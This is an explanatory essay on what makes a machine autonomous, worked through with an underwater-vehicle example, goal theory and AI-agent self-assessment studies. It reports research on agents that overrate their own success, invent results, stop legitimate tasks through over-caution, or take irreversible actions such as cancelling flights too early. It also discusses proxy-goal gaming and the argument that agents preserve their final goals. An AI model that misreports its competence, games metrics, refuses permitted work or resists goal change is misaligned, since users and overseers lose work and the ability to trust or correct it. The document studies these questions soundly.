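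The difference appears when a change occurs that the list doesn't cover. If a survey adds a waypoint E, the planner needs a few new lines in its map, while the engineers have to recompute the list. If the navy wants the vehicle at C instead of D, the planner needs a new goal and the list is useless. This suggests judging a machine by how it handles cases nobody prepared for, rather than by what it does on one trip. Gammelli and colleagues similarly require autonomous robots to be able to "implement novel courses of action".

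Courses of action can be more or less novel. B–C–D is a new sequence, but both of its legs were already on the map. The planner could not have produced a plan to cut the net or drift past it on the current unless someone had first described those actions to it. Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner report a related distinction from software engineering between "open" adaptation, where a system can take on new behaviours while it runs, and "closed" adaptation, where it can't. The planner's set of actions is closed, but the set of routes it can build from them may be enormous. The Board asked for new courses of action, not new kinds of action, so a closed set should be enough.

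Machine learning makes the verbs "compose" and "select" harder to apply. Gammelli and colleagues explain that some newer robots learn to map what their sensors detect directly to what their motors do. A car of this kind might steer around a fallen tree along a path that nobody stored, without comparing it to any other path. The car hasn't composed and selected a course of action if the phrase describes a procedure inside the machine, but it arguably has if the phrase describes what the machine can accomplish. Gammelli and colleagues favour something like the second view, since they hold that a robot still needs the functions of perceiving, thinking and acting even when the boundaries between them blur. The Board's word "capability" also suggests the second view.

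But one cannot then exclude the vehicle with the list because of how it works inside and admit the car because of what it achieves. A consistent test would measure how far each can go beyond the cases its makers prepared. The car may handle many trees that were not in its training data, while the vehicle with the list can handle only what is on the list. This test would place machines on a scale, without a sharp boundary between automation and autonomy.

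### Whether autonomy is just unpredictability

A planner can do things its designers did not foresee, and British military doctrine once came close to defining autonomy as behaviour that an observer cannot predict. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, which the government has since withdrawn and replaced, described an automated system's output as predictable to anyone who knows its rules. It said that an autonomous aircraft's individual actions might not be predictable, although its overall activity would be.

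The underwater vehicle shows why that addition matters. The planner's route is harder to predict than the script's, because it depends on what the vehicle meets on the way. But its arrival at D is easier to predict, because the planner gets there whether or not the leg from B is open, while the script needs that leg. The Defense Science Board wanted both autonomy and predictability, which would be impossible if autonomy were simply unpredictability. It listed low predictability among the barriers to trusting autonomous systems.

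Unpredictability also depends on what the observer knows. A fisherman who sees the vehicle swing toward C may be surprised, but an engineer with the map, the costs and the search rule could have quickly worked out the turn by hand. If surprise were the measure of autonomy, giving the fisherman this information would make the vehicle less autonomous without changing it. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014), a theoretical paper, argues that no bounded system is autonomous in the literal sense of determining its own behaviour, but that every system appears autonomous to observers with limited information. Judging autonomy by how a system appears to such observers would therefore not distinguish one machine from another.

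Randomness or a fault can also make a machine unpredictable. A vehicle that tossed a coin at every waypoint would be much less predictable than the planner, but it would not compose a course of action and would often run out of energy. A broken thermostat can be very unpredictable.

A mathematical version of the proposal does not depend on any particular observer. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) considers questions of the form "will this agent, in these surroundings, ever reach a state with property $P$?" Such a question is undecidable if no procedure can answer it correctly for every starting state. The paper's theorem is that if an agent is autonomous, in the paper's formal sense, the question is undecidable for at least one non-trivial property, however well informed the observer is.

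The underwater planner composes and selects courses of action, but by the theorem it is too simple to be autonomous in the paper's sense. The vehicle can be in four places with nine possible energy levels, from 0 to 8. The leg B–D is either open or blocked, and the vehicle either has that information or doesn't. There are therefore at most 144 combinations, and a person could follow each to its end and answer any such question about them. The theorem also shows only that autonomy implies undecidability, not the reverse. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish, but nobody concludes from this that a program is autonomous.

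The proposal is right that planning is most useful when the surroundings are unpredictable. A vehicle that always took the route A–B–D through calm, empty water would gain nothing from a planner. Policy guidance produced in 2013–14 by MCDC, a multinational military development programme, describes autonomy as letting systems reach their goals in "unpredictable and unstructured environments", whereas automatic functioning needs fixed inputs, fixed rules and defined outputs.

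Surprising behavior can still be evidence of planning, particularly for someone who can't look inside the machine. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) points out that existing ways of scoring autonomy don't work when a machine is observed in the wild, where the observer may know only what the machine does. One surprising detour would tell the observer little, because it could come from a stored contingency plan, a new plan or a fault. Sensible detours around twenty different obstacles would be much better evidence. Surprise alone isn't enough because the detours would also have to make sense given some goal.

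### The Board's forecast and its own examples

A selection of entries from the Defense Science Board's forecast for its four groups of technologies shows where it placed planning:

| Group | Available when the Board wrote | Likely in the near term | Possible in the long term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | object recognition | perception combined with motor skills | understanding of whole scenes |
| Think/Decide | rule-based decisions on specific tasks; learning from training data | option generation and pruning; recognition of anomalies | definition of goals; judgment and intuition |
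| Act | routing | avoidance of obstacles | movement through dense, changing surroundings |
| Team | rule-based coordination of several platforms | trust suited to a machine's abilities, under defined conditions | understanding of intent |

"Option generation, pruning" is nearly a paraphrase of "compose and select". In the search above, the planner generated partial routes and pruned any that were worse than another route to the same place. The Board thus defined autonomy by an ability that it treated, in its own table, as not yet available. Yet it said autonomy was already changing the world through data analysis, web search, recommendation engines and forecasting, and wrote that "autonomous systems are now required to find trends and analyze patterns". The table also lists rule-based decisions among the capabilities of autonomous systems, although the Board had excluded systems governed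 by prescriptive rules.

The Board has a reasonable defence on option generation. Its table lists routing as already available, and a program that finds a route composes a course of action. Spacecraft had gone further many years earlier. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes Remote Agent, a NASA system that took over tasks normally reserved for mission operators, including generating and ordering activities and recovering from failures on board. It flew on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in 1998. Frost reports that the probe ran completely autonomously for 29 hours and responded to real and simulated failures. He also reports that Earth Observing 1, a satellite launched in 2000, detected unusual heat at Mount Erebus in Antarctica in 2004, scheduled another observation and identified the eruption by itself.

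The Board almost certainly knew that some machines could already generate options, and it probably meant a general ability to do so in messier domains. The entry shares a cell of the table with models of social behaviour and reasoning based on cultural values, which are very different from finding a path between waypoints. Elsewhere the Board described how military staff plan air operations over several days, choosing targets, weighing risks and coordinating forces on land, at sea and in the air. It put autonomous planning of such operations among its "stretch problems". Generating good options for them would be much harder than what Remote Agent did.

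The rule-based entries are easier to explain because the Board introduced the table as an assessment of underlying technologies. An autonomous system may well contain some fixed rules, such as those in the drone's flight controller.

The Board could also reply that autonomy comes in degrees. It wrote that valuable applications could use "limited-scope autonomous capabilities" without anyone solving the problem of general intelligence. Frost similarly credited the Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner, with "marginal autonomy". It works out the shape of a room, avoids obstacles and chooses when to recharge, but it gets stuck and can't clean its own brushes. A route planner might also have a small amount of autonomy, limited to choosing routes.

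Treating composition as a matter of degree works for machines that compose narrow kinds of plans, but not for all of the Board's examples. A recommendation engine generates a set of products and ranks them, which resembles composing and selecting, but a list of products isn't a sequence of steps toward a goal. If each recommendation counted as a one-step course of action, the thermostat's "on" and "off" would count too. Software that finds patterns in data fits the definition even less well, because it outputs a description and someone else decides what to do about it. Since some of the Board's examples don't compose courses of action at all, a program's similarity to one of them doesn't show that it meets the definition.

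## Knowledge of the world, of itself and of the situation

The underwater vehicle found its way around the net because its planner had a map and a battery reading. If either had been wrong, the same search would have produced a bad route. The 2016 definition therefore requires an autonomous system to choose its courses of action based on its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation.

The Defense Science Board did not separately define a machine's knowledge of the world, itself and the situation, but its chapter on trust gives examples of the first two. A machine's awareness of its environment ranges from detecting ice on a wing to detecting that someone is sending it false GPS signals. Its self-awareness ranges from reading the battery level to detecting that it is operating outside the conditions its designers assumed. Knowledge in a machine can be stored information that affects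 what the machine does next, so none of this requires consciousness.

### Keeping the map current

A world model is a machine's stored description of its surroundings. The vehicle's world model contains the waypoints, the legs between them and its own position. GPS signals don't reach far underwater, so the vehicle has to estimate its position from its speed and heading, and the error grows as it travels.

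Suppose this method puts the vehicle 100 metres from A, with a standard error of 10 metres. Its sonar then picks up a charted rock, which puts it at 110 metres with a standard error of 5. A common way to combine the two estimates is to divide each by its squared error, so that the more precise one counts for more:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{100/10^2 + 110/5^2}{1/10^2 + 1/5^2} = 108$$

The vehicle now records its position as 108 metres, with a standard error of about 4.5 metres, smaller than that of either estimate alone. But if the sonar has mistaken one rock for another, the correction makes the model wrong while lowering its estimated uncertainty. False GPS signals can have the same effect on an aircraft's model.

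The vehicle also has to decide how long to rely on what it has recorded. It correctly marked the leg from B to D as blocked, but a fishing crew may haul in the net an hour later. A vehicle that never deletes an obstacle will eventually avoid places that have long been clear.

### A fault that the map doesn't show

A self-model is a machine's description of its own health, resources and abilities. Suppose the vehicle is at B with 6 units of energy left and has just planned the route through C to D. Weed then wraps around the propeller and doubles the energy each leg uses.

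| Course from B | Normal energy use | Energy use with the fault | Result with 6 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| On through C to D | 4 | 8 | 2 units short |
| Back to A | 2 | 4 | arrives with 2 left |

A vehicle whose self-model doesn't include the fault sets off for C and arrives with 4 units. The last leg, to D, now takes 6 units, so the vehicle stops two-thirds of the way there. A vehicle that has updated its consumption figure calculates that D is out of reach and turns back.

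A battery gauge alone would not save the vehicle, because the reading of 6 units is correct but the planner's estimate of how far they will take the vehicle is wrong. The self-model has to combine health (the fouled propeller) and resources (6 units) into an estimate of competence (the vehicle can reach A but not D).

The vehicle can detect the fault by comparing its actual energy use with the expected amount, but it has to do so early. Halfway from B to C, it has used 1 unit instead of half a unit and has 5 left, exactly enough to return to B (1 unit) and then to A (4 units). Beyond that point it can't reach either A or D.

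In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) use this kind of comparison to decide when a robot should reassess its confidence in a task. Their algorithm runs a fast statistical test of whether the robot's observations still match its model's predictions. They tried it in a simulated delivery task. In the underwater vehicle, such a test would have to respond within half a leg without sending the vehicle home whenever it met a slight current.

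The monitoring equipment can fail too. Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner summarize work on dependable computing by Avižienis and colleagues, who stressed "self-checking", which implies that fault-handling mechanisms also need protection from faults. If one electrical problem drained the battery and made the gauge read too high, the vehicle's comparison could fail to detect the problem.

### A ship above C

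Now suppose the propeller is clean and the vehicle is again at B with 6 units, but its microphones pick up a ship above C. The map of the legs is still correct, and so is the self-model, which shows a healthy vehicle with enough energy. To decide whether to go on, the planner also needs information about what the ship is doing.

Mica Endsley, a specialist in how people work with complex systems, divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant things in one's surroundings, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and predicting what they will do in the near future. *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997) applied these levels to combat.

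For the vehicle, the first level is detecting a stationary ship above C. The second is recognizing that the ship is lowering a dredge, which could hit anything passing through C. The third is estimating how long the ship will stay. If hovering at B uses 1 unit an hour, the vehicle can wait two hours and still have the 4 units it needs to reach D. It should wait if the ship will probably leave within an hour, and return to A if the ship will be there all day.

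Knowledge of the situation is mainly an assessment of what the facts about the world and the machine mean for the machine's goal, rather than a third set of facts. The ship's presence is a fact about the world, and engineers could handle it by marking C as closed, but only after someone or something had judged that this ship closes C. If the vehicle's job were to photograph dredgers, the same ship would be a reason to go to C.

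Endsley and Jones, writing about people, noted that a novice may perceive the same things as an expert but be much worse at putting them together. The Board's 2016 forecast put machines in a similar position, with object recognition well ahead of understanding whole scenes.

### The envelope of competence

The Board wanted people or machines to be able to check that a system is within its "envelope of competence", but a fixed list of limits may not be enough for this. D is within the underwater vehicle's envelope before the weed catches the propeller and outside it afterwards, although D hasn't moved. The Board recognized that such boundaries depend on the situation and may change. It described programming the limits directly or, more comprehensively, running simulations alongside the system as it operates. It also suggested giving human teammates a record of the machine's training, like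 a soldier's service history.

An engineer ashore could also spot the doubled consumption from the battery readings, but she may have no radio link or may not be paying attention. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, warned that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. That is a good reason for a machine to monitor itself and report what it finds.

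The simplest useful report is a probability of success. *Can you do this?*, a paper on robots that discuss their abilities before, during and after a mission, shows how much information that takes. *Can you do this?* (2020) describes a robot that can give its probability of completing a task, but only if it already has a success probability for every action involved. Suppose a robot has to find a cup, grasp it and hand it over, with chances of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95. If the steps fail independently, the overall chance is

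$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.81$$

If the cup is wet, the figure for grasping and the total no longer apply. The paper suggests that a robot with a good enough model of its environment could instead simulate the action many times under the new conditions and use those results. Its self-assessment would then depend on that model.

Other researchers have tried different sources of information. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) derives several "self-confidence factors" from the parts of a robot's decision-making software, so a low score can point to a particular weakness. In *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020), a person fills gaps in the robot's knowledge, and the robot needs less help over time. The paper lists uncertainty and changes in competence among the unsolved problems, and the fouled propeller involves both.

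People also have to make sense of the estimate. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), participants read, for example, that a robot was estimated to succeed three times out of five at putting a drinks can in a basket, that it might fail by dropping the can, and that it had succeeded seven times out of ten at a similar task. They then rated whether they would trust it to work alone. The description of the likely failure matters because a 60% chance of success may be acceptable if the robot might drop a can, but not if it might drop a kettle.

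### Whether AI agents can predict their own success

A language model can estimate its probability of success for almost any task, without the table of action probabilities that the robot needed, but the estimate may be wrong. Researchers measure overconfidence, which is the average predicted chance of success minus the actual success rate, and discrimination, which is how well the estimates separate tasks the model can do from tasks it can't. A common measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

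A model that solves 35% of its tasks and predicts a 35% chance of success on each has no overconfidence on average, but its estimates are useless for choosing which tasks to attempt.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family, where they seemed both better at it and less overconfident.

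In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row and repeated this 512 times. A success earned $1 and a failure lost $1, so a contract was worth accepting only if the chance of success was above one half. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could do would average 50 cents per contract offered. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made roughly nothing. The models' choices were approximately rational given their own estimates, so the main problem was that the estimates were wrong, as with the vehicle with the fouled propeller.

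In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate after every tool call on 499 software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others. The study had no human comparison group for these tasks, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

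In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found similar problems on 100 harder software tasks. For each task, one agent wrote a solution and other agents, built on the same model, estimated its chance of success, some before seeing any attempt and others after reviewing the finished work.

| Model | Actual success | Average prediction after review | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after review |
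|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The agents discriminated slightly better before seeing a solution than afterwards. None of the three differences was statistically significant on its own, but all went the same way. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was.

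The agents' doubts were not much more informative than their confidence. Agents monitoring Claude's work lowered their average estimate of its chance of success from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. That removed the overconfidence, but the estimates fell slightly more on tasks that Claude went on to solve than on those it failed. Telling reviewers to look for bugs also reduced overconfidence, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions almost equally, so it did not help to tell them apart.

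These experiments mostly test self-knowledge, because a capable enough agent could have done the tasks. Other tasks are impossible for any agent. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) separate the two kinds of task by considering what a task permits as well as what the agent can do. In one of their examples, the user asks an agent to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. The agent needs to recognize from the situation that no amount of skill will help.

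GPT-5.5 received 64 tasks with a hidden or obvious obstacle of this kind, along with instructions for abandoning a task. It identified the obstacle in 54 cases but responded correctly in only 26. The scoring was strict, since the agent had to abandon the task itself, give the right reason and avoid inventing a result. Even so, the gap shows that information can be present in an agent's reasoning without controlling what it does. The Board similarly wrote of machines in general that awareness of a change is not enough without the ability to adapt to it.

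Chen and colleagues raised the score by changing the instructions and control software around the model. On the tasks they used for tuning, correct responses rose from 45% to 94%. But in a separate set of customer-service tasks, an agent tuned only to stop at obstacles did no better than before on new impossible tasks, and its success on new feasible tasks fell from 59% to 28%.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for that sort of excessive caution with 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should act on one and hold back on the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and a model's skill at the tasks was largely unrelated to whether it stopped when it should. Some agents cancelled a traveller's flight before checking whether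 they could book another, so they found the problem too late, like the vehicle that notices its fault at C.

### Brooks's objection

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued around 1990 that robots could act well with little or no internal model. A map may be out of date by the time a robot has finished planning with it, so Brooks thought a robot should keep sensing the world and react to what it finds. He built robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, each of which linked sensors fairly directly to motors. One robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drinks cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so it could grasp a can without a detailed model of it.

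If a robot can do this in an untidy office, it seems odd to require internal knowledge for autonomy. Simple rules can also work surprisingly well for the underwater vehicle. If it turns around and retraces its path when it has used half its energy, it will get home without a map, because the way back takes as much energy as the way out. The rule still works if weed on the propeller doubles the vehicle's energy use from the start, because both halves of the trip are affected equally.

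The rule fails if the fault begins at B. The vehicle reaches C with 4 of its original 8 units, turns around as instructed and needs 6 to get home. Engineers could use a different rule, such as "turn back if the motor draws too much power". That would save the vehicle in this case but strand it in others. If there is no net and the fault begins halfway from B to D, the vehicle has 4.5 units left and needs 3 to finish the trip but 7 to return to A.

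The right choice depends on how much energy the vehicle would use to reach each destination, which it can't sense because the destinations are far away and the energy hasn't been used yet. Sensing can replace a model for things within a robot's reach, such as the can between Herbert's fingers, but not for the rest of a long journey. Many robots combine the two, reacting directly to nearby obstacles and using a model to plan the route.

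Brooks's argument is still a reason not to read the knowledge requirement as requiring a detailed map. A machine needs only the information that its choices depend on, and it may do better to look again than to store what it saw. But even without the knowledge requirement, Herbert might not be autonomous under the 2016 definition, because the robot would still have to compose and select courses of action, and it is doubtful that a set of reflexes does either.

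### Part of autonomy, or part of reliability?

The knowledge requirement could describe what autonomy is or what makes an autonomous system safe to rely on. The vehicle with the fouled propeller suggests that it does some of each. Before the vehicle detected the fault, it composed a route through C and selected it over going home. It planned as well as ever, but from a wrong consumption figure. It therefore seems to have remained autonomous between the moment the weed caught the propeller and the moment it corrected the figure.

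But the vehicle couldn't plan without any information about itself, because the planner needs to have data on which actions the vehicle can take and how much energy it has. The vehicle therefore needs some self-knowledge to compose a course of action, and that self-knowledge must be accurate for the course of action to work. The same is true of the software agents. Gemini 3 Pro could plan and carry out long series of edits even though its reviewers predicted a success rate more than three times the actual one. People also misjudge their abilities, and others don't usually conclude from this that they lack autonomy.

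The Board's definition says that an autonomous system "must" be able to choose based on knowledge of itself, yet the report's chapter on trust lists a lack of self-awareness among the characteristics that may undercut trust in autonomous systems. If self-knowledge were strictly necessary, a machine without it wouldn't be autonomous, so it couldn't be an untrustworthy autonomous system. The Board probably meant that autonomy requires only a little self-knowledge, while trust requires much more.

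A machine can also meet the definition without anyone else being able to check it. A vehicle with an excellent self-model but no way to report it could plan well, but its operator couldn't tell whether it was operating within its competence. A buyer who needs to rely on the vehicle would have to specify more than autonomy, including how accurate its estimates must be and how soon it must report a fault. In this example, the vehicle would have to detect the doubled consumption before it was halfway from B to C.

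## Who sets the goals and the limits

The underwater vehicle chose its route to D, a destination set by somebody else. The Defense Science Board's 2016 definition allows for that, because it requires an autonomous system to be able to choose courses of action that reach goals, but doesn't require it to choose the goals. The Board's forecast listed defining goals among the abilities that machines might acquire in the long term, so the Board can hardly have thought that every autonomous system already needed it. The sentence on delegation also implies that someone else hands over a decision and limits what the system may do with it.

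Several computer scientists and a long line of philosophers hold the stricter view that an agent is autonomous only if it generates its own goals or at least chooses between them.

### Choosing means and choosing ends

Kazunori Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, calls the two abilities weak and strong autonomy. A system with weak autonomy uses its own judgement to choose actions, but its goals come from outside. A system with strong autonomy can also set its own goals and values. The underwater vehicle has weak autonomy, but it would have strong autonomy if it could decide to map coral instead of going to D.

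In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) had similarly distinguished "executive" from "motivational" autonomy, and his slides (2011) describe having one's own goals as the complete form of autonomy. He also thinks that a description of something as "autonomous" is incomplete unless it specifies from whom and for which goal. The vehicle is autonomous from its operator in choosing a route, but not from the navy in choosing a destination.

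Authors use these labels differently. In *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe use "weak" for the view that autonomy is independence from others, which is different from choosing means.

If autonomy requires self-generated goals, very few robots have it. *Behavior believability in virtual worlds*, a paper on computer-controlled characters, classes an agent as automated if its creator set its goals at design time, however adaptive its behaviour looks. The underwater planner meets the Board's test for autonomy but would be automated under this definition, even if there is no disagreement about how the vehicle works.

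### A chess program and a dog

Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, asked why most people would call a dog autonomous but not a chess computer, even though the computer does something much harder. They concluded that the computer has the wrong kind of goal. They argued that unpredictability couldn't explain the difference, because on the standard scientific view a dog is a physical mechanism too. Movement didn't seem to explain it either, since a chess computer with eyes and arms that moved its own pieces would still strike most people as less autonomous than a fish.

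They started from a definition of a goal as a pair:

$$G = (s_c, S_f), \quad s_c \notin S_f$$

$s_c$ is the current state and $S_f$ is the set of final states that would satisfy the goal. For the vehicle at B, $S_f$ contains every state in which it is at D, and the goal ends when it gets there. Other goals never end. A child who has to wash the dishes in the sink will eventually finish, but a maid who has to keep clean dishes in the cupboard will not, because people keep using them. Covrigaru and Lindsay call goals like the maid's "homeostatic" and admit that they don't fit the formula well.

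In Covrigaru and Lindsay's account, an autonomous system has several top-level goals, which don't merely serve other goals, and chooses which to pursue. Some of these goals are homeostatic. The system doesn't have to invent any of its top-level goals. A person deciding between television and the cinema decides autonomously even if she already had both goals. Covrigaru and Lindsay thought a deterministic system couldn't have a truly new goal anyway, since it must either take the goal from outside or create it as a subgoal of one it already has.

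The chess program has one top-level goal, to win. It may be very good at choosing how to win, but it can't choose a different goal. Learning wouldn't change this. Yamada notes that in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, human designers typically define the reward in advance. Even if the program discovered its own openings this way, its goal would still be to win because someone chose to reward winning.

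A dog moves between eating, sleeping, playing and guarding the house. Whether it counts as strongly autonomous depends on how much one asks for:

| Ability | Chess program | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses means to a goal | yes, extremely well | yes, within narrow limits |
| Chooses which of several goals to pursue | no | yes |
| Revises its most basic goals | no | probably not |

If strong autonomy means choosing between goals, the dog has it. If it means choosing one's basic goals, the dog probably lacks it, as the chess program does, because the dog didn't choose to be an animal that gets hungry.

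The less demanding version is easier for a machine to meet than it sounds. A robotic vacuum cleaner has to clean floors and keep its battery charged, and it switches between the two. If these are separate top-level goals, the vacuum cleaner is more autonomous than the chess champion. If charging is only a way of getting the floors clean, it has one goal and a subgoal. We can't tell from its behaviour which description is right. This would not trouble Covrigaru and Lindsay, who regarded autonomy as a matter of degree that belongs to an observer's description of a system, but an army needs a firmer definition to write a purchase contract.

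### Where a machine's own goals would come from

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, gave a stricter definition that allows no degrees of autonomy. They counted anything that serves a goal as an agent, even a coffee cup, though the goal of holding coffee belongs to the drinker. If every agent took its goals from another agent, no goal would have an origin. Some agents must therefore generate their own goals, and only these are autonomous.

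For Luck and d'Inverno, autonomous agents generate their goals from "motivations," which are standing desires or preferences. Greed, for example, may produce the goal of robbing a bank. Their machine example is a factory robot motivated by achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Achievement leads it to fit tyres to cars. When its power runs low, hunger may replace that goal with recharging, and if it is about to overheat, self-preservation can produce the goal of pausing. They call this robot autonomous because it generates its own goals in response to its surroundings, without anyone imposing them.

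But somebody did decide that this robot would find achievement in fitting tyres. The word "motivation" may also add little, as a simple version of the underwater vehicle shows. Suppose the vehicle's curiosity has a constant strength of 5, its hunger equals 8 minus its remaining units of energy, and the stronger motivation sets the goal. Hunger exceeds curiosity when fewer than 3 units remain, so the vehicle does exactly what it would do under the rule "recharge below 3 units." With dozens of motivations that rise and fall together, nobody could write such a short rule, and the machine's goals might surprise its makers. That difference is real, but it looks like one of degree, and Luck and d'Inverno wanted an absolute one.

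### Self-government

Philosophers have reason to require more of autonomy than acting on motivations that someone else installed. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law," and Kant described autonomy as giving oneself the law. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, finds the engineers' usage "oddly weak" by comparison. A self-driving car decides how to reach an address safely, but it would also knock down every stop sign in the district if someone had programmed it to.

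Having a programmer does not necessarily rule out self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes four families of theory that treat the origin of a person's motives differently. On "coherentist" accounts, people govern themselves when their motives fit their own point of view, wherever that point of view came from, so an addict who has no objection to her addiction can be autonomous. A second family requires that people be able to respond to the actual reasons for and against what they do. A third requires that they be able to examine their motives by their own reasoning, so someone whose upbringing left her unable to question her beliefs would in effect be governed by her "programmers." Under the fourth, people are not autonomous if their motives result entirely from causes outside their control, a condition that may exclude people as well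 as machines.

The underwater vehicle fails the coherentist test because it has no point of view on its goals, and it fails the third test because it can't question them. The fact that it was built in a factory is decisive only under the fourth test.

Margaret Boden treats self-government as a matter of degree, and Wheeler adapts her account to machines in *Autonomy*. On this account, an agent has more autonomy the more its own experience has shaped its behaviour, the more its control mechanisms arose from within rather than from a designer, and the more it can reflect on those mechanisms and change them. Wheeler thinks a fully autonomous agent would also have to arrive at its own plan of life and revise it in the light of experience.

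There is also an argument that no rational machine would ever replace its final goal. Totschnig calls it the finality argument and attributes it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others. A rational agent judges every action by how well it serves its final goal. Replacing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so the agent has a reason not to replace it, and no higher goal could supply a reason to do so. A mine-hunting machine that could switch its goal to photographing fish would predict that it would find fewer mines after the switch, so it would keep its original goal.

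Totschnig answers that an agent understands its goal through its understanding of the world, so the goal can shift as the agent learns. He considers a machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. If it has used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it, the machine has to decide whether the bent wires it goes on making are still paper clips, and its original instructions may not help. This is a good objection to the idea that a goal stays fixed while everything else an agent believes changes. It doesn't by itself show that an agent could give itself the law, since a machine that refines its idea of a paper clip may still be trying to make paper clips. Totschnig's case for full autonomy relies more on his second claim, that an agent's view of whether a goal is valid also depends on its understanding of the world.

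### Broad goals and useful machines

An engineer could accept all this and still think the 2016 definition is demanding enough, because the same thing can be a goal in itself or a step towards a broader goal. If the navy orders the vehicle to C, C is the goal, but if the navy orders it to D, the vehicle may make C a subgoal. A system with a broad enough goal sets most of its goals itself. If the order is to keep the harbour free of mines, for example, the vehicle has to decide where to search, in what order and when to recharge, and the navy may never mention C or D.

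Soar, a program architecture designed for general intelligence, generated its own subgoals automatically, but Covrigaru and Lindsay denied that this was enough for autonomy, because a subgoal depends on the goal above it. If the navy closes the harbour, the vehicle's reasons for visiting C, D and the charging station disappear together. A dog that loses interest in a ball still has other goals, because they don't depend on the ball.

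The same distinction helps with claims about recent AI. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes agentic AI as generating, prioritizing and modifying its own objectives. An agent asked to organize a conference may well set itself the objective of finding a hotel, then drop it on learning that the venue has rooms. This is impressive planning but still weak autonomy, because the user set the goal of organizing a conference. Showing strong autonomy would require an objective that doesn't serve anything the agent was asked or trained to pursue, and even then a fault might be a better explanation.

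*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig from computer science, discusses the gap between an abstract goal and the fixed, measurable quantity that often replaces it in software. If "keep the harbour safe" becomes "find as many mines as possible per day," the vehicle may spend all its time where mines are easiest to find, which is an excellent way to meet the written goal but a poor way to keep the harbour safe.

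The engineers also reply that buyers wouldn't want a machine with its own ends. Luck and colleagues accept that such a machine could refuse a request. In their theory, an autonomous agent adopts someone else's goal only if that suits its own motivations, so one has to persuade it, as one might persuade a colleague to help write a paper. Few navies would want a minehunter that could refuse a task. Luck and d'Inverno, in *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory*, grant that many tasks suited to software agents don't need autonomous behaviour, and warn that autonomy in their strong sense could be very dangerous in tank or missile control. They suggest that designers could guide such agents by choosing the right motivations, but the better this works, the less it matters in practice whether the machine's goals are its own.

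The philosophers were explaining what self-government is, so the reply about usefulness doesn't refute them. It does explain why the Board, which was advising a buyer, would have had little use for their definition.

### What a delegation contains

If a machine doesn't set its own ends, someone has to say what it may decide and how far it may go. The Board wrote that the entity acts within specific boundaries but gave no general list of them. Most limits that an operator might want concern place, time or permitted acts:

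| Limit | Example for the underwater vehicle | How a good plan could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | keep out of the marine reserve around C | the cheapest route crosses the reserve |
| Time | be at D or back at A by 18:00 | a slower speed saves energy |
| Permitted acts | photograph objects but never touch them | pushing the net aside clears the direct leg |

These limits differ from the vehicle's envelope of competence. The vehicle can reach C but isn't allowed to go there. Once weed has fouled its propeller, it can't reach D, though it is still allowed to. Engineers could learn a good deal about what the vehicle can do by testing it in a tank, but they wouldn't learn what its operator has allowed.

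People can delegate only the authority they have. The operator may be allowed to choose the vehicle's route, but if a conservation agency controls the reserve, neither she nor her commander can authorize a trip through C. The Board's phrase "authorized entity" does not specify who grants the authority, so an actual order has to name who does.

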